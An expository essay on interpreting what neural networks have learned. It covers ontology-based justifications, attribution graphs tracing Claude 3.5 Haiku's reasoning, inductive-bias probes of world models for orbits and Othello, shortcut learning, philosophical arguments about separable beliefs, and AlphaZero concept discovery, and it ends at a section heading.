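De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, moved part of the explanation inside the network. They trained three image networks, each to recognize one type of train in simple drawings, with about 99% accuracy. The networks never saw the ontology, which the researchers wrote by hand. It includes these statements:

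- A train with at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any kind, is a long train.
- A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train.
- LongFreightTrain(x) ↔ LongTrain(x) ∧ FreightTrain(x)
- TypeB(x) ↔ PassengerTrain(x) ∨ LongFreightTrain(x)

For each concept of interest, the researchers trained a mapping network to read it from the image network's activations. Each mapping network needed about 1,000 labelled pictures, and on average 5% of the available activations were enough.

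In their example, the type B network correctly classifies a picture i as type B. From the ontology alone, one could conclude only that i shows either a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks report LongTrain(i), FreightTrain(i) and ¬PassengerTrain(i). A logical reasoner then searches for a justification, a minimal set of axioms and observations from which the network's output follows. It finds

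1. LongTrain(i), from a mapping network;
2. FreightTrain(i), from a mapping network;
3. the definition of LongFreightTrain, which with 1 and 2 gives LongFreightTrain(i);
4. the definition of TypeB, which then gives TypeB(i).

The set is minimal because the conclusion no longer follows if any one of the four is removed. The proof does not use the observation that i is not a passenger train.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 pictures per network. One picture can have several.

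| Network | Accuracy of its mapping networks | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 92.6–99.4% | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.3–97.0% | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 95.0–99.2% | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Correct" here means that the mapping networks were right about the train in the picture, not that the network reached its answer by the steps in the proof.

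### Who supplied the axioms

The axioms come from the ontology, and the training labels follow the same definitions. Any network that learns the labels must therefore agree with the axioms about its final answer, however it arrives there. For example, the definition of type B is logically equivalent to

TypeB(x) ↔ (PassengerTrain(x) ∨ LongTrain(x)) ∧ (PassengerTrain(x) ∨ FreightTrain(x)).

An ontology written this way would justify the same answer through "passenger or long" and "passenger or freight", without using "long freight train". The network might compute either version, or neither.

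Some evidence suggests that the concepts, at least, are the network's own. The mapping networks generally worked best for concepts relevant to the type of train a network had learned to identify. None could detect whether a train had a car with an open roof, which is irrelevant to all three types. The concept "long train" is also irrelevant to type C, but a mapping network could detect it from the type C network, probably because most type C trains in the collection are long.

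In another check, the researchers covered parts of each picture with a grey square and recorded how the mapping networks responded. The responses made sense for the concept in 94% of the pictures, so the mapping networks react to the right wagons. This check did not test whether the large network uses the concepts, but an interchange intervention could. If it does, replacing the part of its activations that encodes "freight train" with the same part from a long train without freight should make it stop answering "type B". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output, and compare them to the reasons people give for a choice when asked afterwards.

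### When a shorter rule covers too much

An ontology can also change the content of a rule by shortening it. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, start from two rules that describe a network's behaviour:

p₁ ∧ q → r,  p₂ ∧ q → r.

The ontology adds that p₁ and p₂ are both kinds of p, so p₁ → p and p₂ → p. They then summarize the two rules as

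p ∧ q → r.

They suggest reading p₁ as "oak", p₂ as "maple" and p as "tree". If we also read q as "bench" and r as the answer "park", the summary means that the network answers "park" for any picture with a tree and a bench.

Given the ontology, the summary entails both original rules. If a picture has an oak and a bench, the ontology implies that it has a tree, and the summary then gives "park". The same holds for a maple.

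The originals don't entail the summary. For example, the network might answer "beach" for a picture of a palm and a bench. The picture has no oak or maple, so neither original rule applies and neither is broken. The summary does apply, and it gives the wrong answer. The two versions are equivalent only if we also assume p → p₁ ∨ p₂, which means that every picture with a tree has an oak or a maple. This may be true of the investigator's pictures without being true in general.

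The summary therefore includes a rule about palms and birches that nobody has observed the network using. Before trusting the summary, an investigator has to test the network on the kinds of tree missing from the original examples.

Sarker and colleagues' experiments show that many different descriptions can fit a few examples. They took three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, using existing labels in place of a network's answers. A program then searched a large general ontology for descriptions that fitted only the outdoor pictures. It returned ten, including "contains a window", "contains a land area" and "contains no ceiling", and all ten separated the six pictures perfectly. An outdoor yard with no windows would fit some of these descriptions but not others. In another test, the program described mountain pictures as containing a body of water, because every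 mountain in the sample happened to have a river or lake nearby.

### Tracing which features cause which

Attribution graphs take the links between concepts from the network's own computation instead of from an ontology. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the current method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. Both papers are by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

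Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and usually an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the information at each word. The method replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, which has sparse features like an autoencoder's. An autoencoder describes a single activation, but a transcoder approximates a step of the computation, because it is trained to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. In this version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

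To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers

1. run the prompt and record which features are active;
2. fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on each earlier one, at its values for this prompt;
3. add error nodes for everything the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the totals match the original model exactly;
4. calculate the effect of each active feature s on each later feature t;
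5. remove nodes and links that contribute little to the answer.

With the attention pattern and a few scaling factors fixed, the direct effects simply add up. The effect of s on t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the strength of s and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection between them. If "Dallas" has strength 2 and a weight of 0.6 to "Texas", it contributes 1.2. If "state" contributes 0.3 and an error node 0.1, "Texas" receives 1.6 in total, and the graph shows where each part came from.

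### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out the state. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin".

As a complex assumption, the rule would be

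∀x ∀y ∀z (InState(x, y) ∧ CapitalOf(z, y) → CapitalForCity(z, x)).

If x is in state y and z is the capital of y, then z is the right answer for x. The rule combines two relations, and y appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

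These tests are good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step here. But the graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model applies a shortcut alongside the two-step rule. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as successes, which show that a mechanism exists in one setting but not how common it is. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

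The graphs leave out some steps because they hold the attention pattern fixed. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer back to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the attention went. Error nodes can hide just as much. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find what had led to the refusal. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss the important step when, as sometimes happens, it is one feature suppressing another.

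The replacement model may also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

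Related features in the Dallas graph were grouped by hand, which is slow and subjective. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, but it covers only one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores how features influence one another. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) extends the method to trace only what reasoning training added to a model. In its example, the model is about to reconsider its answer with the word "Wait", and the largest contributions come from new features that promote such words. This locates the behaviour but doesn't yet explain why the model reconsiders at that point.

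*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what leads to a concept that a probe reads, not just what leads to the model's output. This is close to a way to state which concepts in earlier layers lead to a given concept in a later one, which Keser and colleagues lacked in 2024.

Links in a graph can be more useful than joint activity for choosing which features of an image generator to change. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two methods for correcting colours that a model tends to give objects by default. Changing features chosen from the attribution graph corrected the colour more often, and ruined the object less often, than changing features that were merely active together. On one of the models, however, changing the features chosen from the graph still ruined a third of the objects.

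### One input or every input

The statement "On this prompt, the Texas features promoted 'Austin'" describes a single run, so in Guarino's terms it belongs in the knowledge base, not the ontology. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that take images and text, notes that fixing the attention pattern makes the model linear only around the given input. On another prompt, attention can carry different information, so the same two features can affect each other differently.

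The direct weight between two features, excluding the route through attention, depends only on the transcoder and so stays the same across inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read general rules from these weights, but found many large ones between features that are never active together, which have no effect on what the model does. They therefore multiplied each weight by the average strength of the earlier feature, counting inputs more when the later feature is strongly active. A weight of 3 between features that are never active together then becomes 0, while a weight of 0.5 from a feature whose average strength is 2 becomes 1. The corrected weights made more sense, but they depend heavily on which features are active together. They also miss inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active with it.

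The best general result for Haiku concerns sums of two numbers below 100, where an investigator can check all 10,000 cases. For 36 + 59, one path computes that 6 + 9 ends in 5, another estimates that the total is around 92, and together they give 95. The weights show the same pattern across the whole set. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both promote numbers ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs these intermediate features. Suppose that a feature could detect "the sum is 5" directly from two digits. Its input would be one amount for the first digit plus another for the second, F(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c, and it would be active when F is positive. But then

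F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4).

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general rule about sums therefore takes more than one step, with narrower concepts in between.

Outside such closed domains, it is harder to tell how general a rule is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Several narrow features may carry out one general rule, so counting the prompts on which a link recurs can underestimate the rule's scope. Replacing many features with one broad label can overestimate it, as can replacing "oak" and "maple" with "tree".

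Beyond the Dallas example, the evidence for the rule about capitals is a similar graph for Oakland and successful swaps between places. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the features of some places other than US states more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such places may fit the mechanism less naturally. The rule may therefore apply more readily to states than to regions in general, and a test across many cities, countries and provinces could find its limits. Such a test relies on features that an investigator has already found, so it can't reveal a rule that the network follows but no feature represents.

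## Assumptions that show only in how a network generalizes

A system can depend on an assumption that no part of it represents. For example, the maker of a glass thermometer marks the liquid's height in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the length between the marks into a hundred equal parts. The readings in between are right only if the liquid rises the same distance for every degree, which normally requires a tube of even width.

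Suppose the two marks are 20 cm apart, and the upper half of the tube has one and a half times the cross-section of the lower half. The lower half holds 10 units of liquid and the upper half 15. At 50 degrees, 12.5 of the 25 units have entered the tube. They fill the lower half and 1.7 cm of the upper half, so the thermometer reads 58. It is still correct at 0 and 100, the only points the maker checked.

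In this sense, an assumption is a statement that must be true for a system's way of extending its data to be right. The glass thermometer's way is right only if the tube's width is even, but the thermometer has no stored entry for that statement. A digital thermometer, by contrast, might store a table of the tube's width at each height, and changing an entry would change the readings.

Engineers sometimes build assumptions of this kind into networks on purpose. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) tests networks that predict motion with an update step designed to conserve energy. This design keeps long forecasts stable, but its assumption is false when the real system loses energy, as a pendulum does in air. No neuron has to represent "energy stays constant" for the network to make this assumption. In most networks, nobody chose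 the assumptions, so an investigator has to infer them from how the network generalizes to new data.

### Which inputs a network treats as alike

Many functions can fit the same few examples and still differ on new cases. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some of these functions rather than others. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner beats another on average over all possible functions, so a learner can do well only where its bias suits the task.

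In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test of whether a network has learned a particular model of the world. They define a world model as a set of states and a function φ that assigns each input to a state. In their simplest case, the input is a series of moves along a line, and the state is the final position. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog that sits on a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". If the frog starts on pad 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on pad 2.

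Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next item in such sequences.
2. Make a small new dataset by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. All sequences that end on the same pad get the same label.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on this dataset, which is called fine-tuning.
4. Record the copy's answers for sequences outside the dataset.
5. Repeat with 100 datasets, then compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

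If the network extends data by position, two sequences that end on the same pad should get the same answer every time, and sequences that end on different pads should agree only by chance. Let m_D(x) be the answer for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),
D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it treats inputs in different states differently. A network that always outputs 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

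The scores do not measure accuracy, because the labels are random and the world model allows many ways to extend them. The probe also does not use activations, so it can detect an assumption without locating where the network stores it.

### Orbits without Newton's law

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

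Newton's mechanics predicts the same orbits from a state of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the transformer was biased towards that state, the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state. They compared the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the state directly. The transformer's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states, and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

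They also fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
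| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance r. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search program did not cause the errors. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, gave m₁ / exp(r), which is also wrong.

The evidence doesn't fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single fixed function. The five formulas are short approximations to that function, and they probably differ because no short formula fits it well. The experiment is good evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's law to extrapolate force data, but much weaker evidence that it follows any of the laws in the table.

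The team ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. But the team didn't tell the models that the numbers they were predicting were forces, and these models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

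### Boards that allow the same moves

The researchers applied the probe to five types of network on two further tasks, the line of positions and the board game Othello. After training, each network's most likely next move was always legal on the line and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the scores for three of the types on both tasks, using a line of five positions. The "untrained" networks skipped training on the task and learned only from the probe's small datasets.

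| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello made the transformer worse at distinguishing different boards and no better at treating the same board consistently. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by those moves. For the trained transformer, D-IB, the measure of how well a network distinguishes boards, was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five types of network showed this gap. When the researchers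 fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

A plausible assumption for these networks is therefore that positions allowing the same moves are alike. This suits the training task, where only the next move matters, but fails for questions such as which player has more discs.

Other research has found a representation of the board inside an Othello network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes read the board's squares from one such network, Othello-GPT, with 88–98% accuracy. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reports that changing the represented board affects the predicted moves, even for boards that ordinary play can't reach. A network can use the board to choose moves and still not draw on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

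The probe's scores also depend on the fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB in Othello was 0.86 and its D-IB 0.36. With 500, they were 0.58 and 0.85. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) warns that the behaviour of fine-tuning is poorly understood. A bias that the probe finds is therefore a property of the network and the fine-tuning procedure together. The trained transformer had clearly learned something useful about boards, since it could learn to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained one.

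### Kepler's ellipses and other replies

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random vector, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for computing distances and therefore forces.

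Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the continuous coordinates of a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. They varied the context length (the number of past positions the network receives) and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

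They conclude that the long-context network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, much as the astronomer Kepler described orbits, while the short-context network computes forces, as Newton did. The long-context network forecast more accurately.

The short-context result is less surprising than it looks. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

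where a(t) is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and a network can compute them just by adding and subtracting its two inputs. The acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, is nearly all that remains to work out. The designers supplied the assumption that only the latest two positions matter, and the network filled in the law. The evidence for both networks also comes from probes, so it shows what is readable and not how they would extend new data.

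In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how networks learn forces from a few examples. They fine-tuned each network on 25 forces per orbit and measured the cosine similarity between predicted and true directions. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.34. A second transformer, trained on positions relative to the star and on the extra task of predicting how its own activations for a planet change over time, averaged 0.54. It kept most of this advantage when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning (0.41 against 0.27). The comparison is based on one training run per design, and 0.54 is still far below the 1 that Newton's law would score.

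The data do contain the inverse-square law. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a different kind of method that recovered it from the orbits of 308 asteroids, and the law held for asteroids left out of the fitting. Ordinary training on prediction does not reliably teach a transformer the law. Supervising the state directly can help. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to predict the state of a Rubik's Cube as well as the moves. The state became easier to read and steer, and the networks improved more from later training on solving the cube.

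### When object and background go together

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a correlation in its training data instead of what its designers meant it to learn. *GridVQA-X* (2026) notes that shortcuts give high accuracy on test data that resemble the training data but fail badly on data that don't. The background hierarchy of animals described earlier would be a shortcut.

Waterbirds, a standard test collection of images, mostly shows water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares an ordinary image classifier on this collection with one whose training also used language. The background strongly influenced the ordinary classifier, and maps of its attention often highlighted the background instead of the bird. The language-guided classifier attended more to the bird and performed better. The difference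 in performance appears on pictures that break the correlation, such as a water bird on land, because the bird and the background suggest different answers.

A small calculation makes the assumption exact. Suppose that 95% of the water birds in the training pictures have water behind them, and 5% of the land birds do. If a new picture shows water, the odds of a water bird rise by a factor of

0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

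That reasoning is sound for pictures like the training ones. In a collection where both types of bird appear equally often in front of water, the factor should be 1. A classifier that still uses 19 depends on the assumption that birds and backgrounds go together as they did in training. It may well have a feature for water and a link from that feature to "water bird", which an investigator could trace as a stored rule. But nothing in the classifier needs to represent the assumption that the correlation will continue.

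Ordinary test pictures would hardly reveal the problem. If 95% of them match the training pattern, a classifier that uses only the background is right on those and wrong on the rest. Removing an input can also expose a shortcut. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chi and colleagues in which models that take pictures and text answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagrams removed. The models must have relied partly on the questions.

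In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning vision-language models on artificial examples helped them with misleading correlations they had not seen in training, but reduced their overall performance. One possible reason is that an image's background is often good evidence of what the image shows.

### Which statement to attribute

The thermometer could be accurate even with an uneven tube. If the liquid expanded one and a half times as fast above 50 degrees, the wider upper half would compensate exactly, and every reading would be right. The height only has to rise in step with the temperature, which is just another way of saying that the scale works. Likewise, any network's generalization strictly requires only that its answers be correct. Any explanation of why they would be correct adds a further assumption, and different assumptions can fit the same answers.

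Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, study this problem for programs that search for equations in data. One example is a planet on a circular orbit of radius R. Gravity accelerates it towards the sun by GM/R², where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. A spring pulling it towards the sun would accelerate it by kR, where k is a constant, and this is the same if k = GM/R³. No amount of data from that orbit can distinguish the two laws. At a distance of 2R, however, gravity gives GM/(4R²) and the spring gives 2GM/R², which is eight times as much.

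Accurate prediction doesn't show that a program has found the correct terms, either. When Gallo and colleagues withheld every correct term from one of these programs, it still found equations that predicted new data perfectly for two of five trajectories in one setting.

Someone who studies a network has an advantage over someone who studies a planet, because they can give the network any input. "Gravity" and "spring" make different predictions at 2R, so the investigator can test what force the network predicts there. "Continue the ellipse" and "use the latest two positions" also make different predictions if something knocks the planet into a new orbit halfway through the sequence. An attribution is justified to the extent that it predicts the network's outputs in cases where its rivals predict something else. The comparison of boards by their legal moves was a test of this kind, although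 it covered only two candidates. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can't produce candidates, so somebody has to propose each one.

The statement should also hold for more than one task. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that world models are not unique when a network has only one task, because several can do it equally well. He suggests adding chaotic motion, which Newton's laws cover and ellipses do not. Being short is poor evidence for a statement by itself, as the formula cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) shows.

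The network's outputs on some inputs may also match none of the candidates. For example, if a network was trained only on the circular orbit, its output at 2R could match neither gravity nor the spring. The statement would then describe the network only within a certain range of inputs, and no known law would describe it outside that range.

### Belief, bias or description

A network need not believe a false statement attributed to it, such as the one about birds, just as a thermometer with an uneven tube has no false belief about its tube. A classifier's feature for water can meet the criterion for representation that Geiger and colleagues use, because the classifier relies on the feature and the feature can be wrong about whether a picture shows water. But there may be no part of the network that could meet this criterion for the statement "backgrounds will go on matching birds".

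"Bias" is a better word than "assumption" because an inductive bias is a tendency to extend data in one way rather than another, and an investigator can measure it without attributing any sentence to the network. The tendency is a fact about the network and its training, and any sentence we use to state it is our own description. Some descriptions are better than others, just as "the tube is even" describes the thermometer's scale better than "the glass is clear".

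Belief would require more, such as one representation that affects many different answers and changes when the evidence does. Fixing the background shortcut in an ordinary classifier takes retraining, because the classifier can't be told that the backgrounds have changed. A language model can be told this in its prompt. It may also be able to state the relevant law, but that is a separate ability from using the law to extend data. The three language models in the force test had learned from large amounts of text about physics, but their predictions mostly didn't follow Newton's law. Repeating the test with a prompt that identifies the numbers as forces would show whether the models couldn't apply the law or only failed to recognize that it applied.

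## Does explaining learned knowledge require finding the ontology first?

An investigator can discover that an image classifier depends on birds matching their backgrounds without finding any part of the network that stands for that assumption. This counts against a claim suggested by the four steps of Keser and colleagues, that nobody can explain what a network has learned until they have found its ontology. The argument for the claim goes like this:

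1. What a network has learned consists of statements about something, such as "every cat is a mammal".
2. People can understand a statement only if they know what its terms mean.
3. Nobody tells the investigator the network's terms in advance.
4. The investigator must therefore find the terms before they can explain what the network has learned.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument shows at most that we must find the ontology's terms first. An ontology also contains assumptions, such as "every cat is a mammal", which is also something the network has learned. Finding the assumptions is therefore part of explaining the learned knowledge and can't be finished beforehand.

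Explaining learned knowledge doesn't require knowing the whole vocabulary, either. Lindsey and colleagues used a few groups of features from a very large dictionary to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, without needing to know what all the other features stood for.

### Whether a network stores separate statements

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon questioned whether networks contain separate statements. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), they trained a small network with four hidden neurons to judge sixteen simple sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The same weights encoded all sixteen. When they trained another network on those sentences plus one more, its weights were quite different. They could find nothing common to both networks that might count as the belief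 that dogs have fur.

People normally treat beliefs as separate causes. Someone may have two beliefs that each give them a reason to go to the office, but act on only one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that it makes no sense to ask which of the sentences stored in their network caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human minds work like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Their argument implies that listing a network's assumptions one by one imposes a division that the network lacks.

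One reply is that beliefs could be patterns of activation, which do differ from sentence to sentence. The three philosophers had anticipated this and answered that activations are momentary, while a person goes on believing that dogs have fur when thinking about something else. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that the division into separate beliefs may appear only at a higher level of description, for example when an investigator groups activations by similarity. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed defining a belief by the range of weights that give the right answer to a sentence, so that two networks can share a belief without sharing any individual weight. But this defines the belief by the network's answers, so it doesn't show that the belief is a separate cause of them.

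Interventions can directly test whether causes are separate. In Haiku, the "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital clearly had different effects on the answer. But in the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested, changing the class of a thing such as Amsterdam also made many other answers about it wrong.

Separability therefore comes in degrees, and it seems to vary between pieces of knowledge. When it is low, a list of statements can still summarize what a network does, but an investigator can't identify one of them as the cause of a particular answer.

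### Finding concepts and rules together

Even if a network does hold separate statements, an investigator may not be able to learn their terms before the statements themselves. W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that experience tests our statements only as a group. Holists about concepts similarly hold that the rules a concept appears in partly determine which concept it is.

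CLIP, for example, has a "pool" feature that groups swimming pools with billiard tables. This grouping makes sense only together with a rule, probably that such pictures go with captions containing the word "pool". An investigator could not identify the concept before considering any rules.

The philosopher David Lewis showed in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) how to define several unknown terms at once. One writes down everything a theory states, replaces each unknown term with a variable, and lets the terms stand for whatever makes the result true. For Haiku, a small part of such a theory could be

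∃X ("Dallas" activates X, and X together with "capital" leads to "Austin"),

where "∃X" means "there is an X such that". In Haiku, the "Texas" features fit this description. The rule tells us what X is, and we can't state the rule without X, so neither comes first.

This works only if there is some limit on what X can be. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell on the grounds that if any collection of pairs counts as a relation, some relation will always fit the description, provided there are enough things. Sutter and colleagues proved much the same about networks. Their theorem shows that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the map between them is unrestricted. Fitting concepts and rules together is therefore informative only if the investigator restricts the candidates, for instance to directions in a latent space,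 and then tests them on new inputs.

Holism also goes too far if every rule helps determine every concept, because two networks that differed in a single rule would then have no concepts in common. Nobody could say that both networks have the concept "cat" but only one treats every cat as a mammal. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this kind of objection in *Holism* (1992). A moderate holist would say that only some rules determine a concept, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which ones do in a network.

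Some people who design networks support the moderate view. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) propose networks that would learn a library of reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some variables and a rule for how they change. They argue that a network can't discover the variables and the mechanisms independently, because a useful variable is one that allows a compact, reusable rule. For example, someone given only a list of a planet's positions has little reason to single out velocity until they try to write a law of motion.

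The four steps therefore work better as a loop. An investigator can start with rough concepts, look for rules that use them, and then split or merge the concepts to make the rules simpler. Understanding a statement requires knowing its terms, but an investigator can learn both at the same time.

### Searching for chess concepts that people lack

Sometimes the terms an investigator needs are already familiar. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between the program's activations and human chess concepts. But the study could find only concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack,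 then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores many possible continuations before choosing one. To find a concept, the researchers

1. collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of its network, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves;
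2. ran the search on each position and recorded the line of play it preferred, as well as several inferior lines;
3. looked for a vector v whose dot product with the activations was higher along the preferred line than along the inferior ones;
4. chose the vector whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero.

The positions in the first step should involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. The other steps amount to minimizing

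‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of an inferior line. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require some margin. The real vectors had up to 16,384 entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the margin is 1, the preferred line has the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the inferior line has (1, 1) and (1, 2). The differences are (1, 0) and (2, −1). The smallest vector that scores at least 1 on both is (1, 0), so the concept is whatever the first number encodes.

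The researchers focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games did. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and those from human games covered 7,857.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

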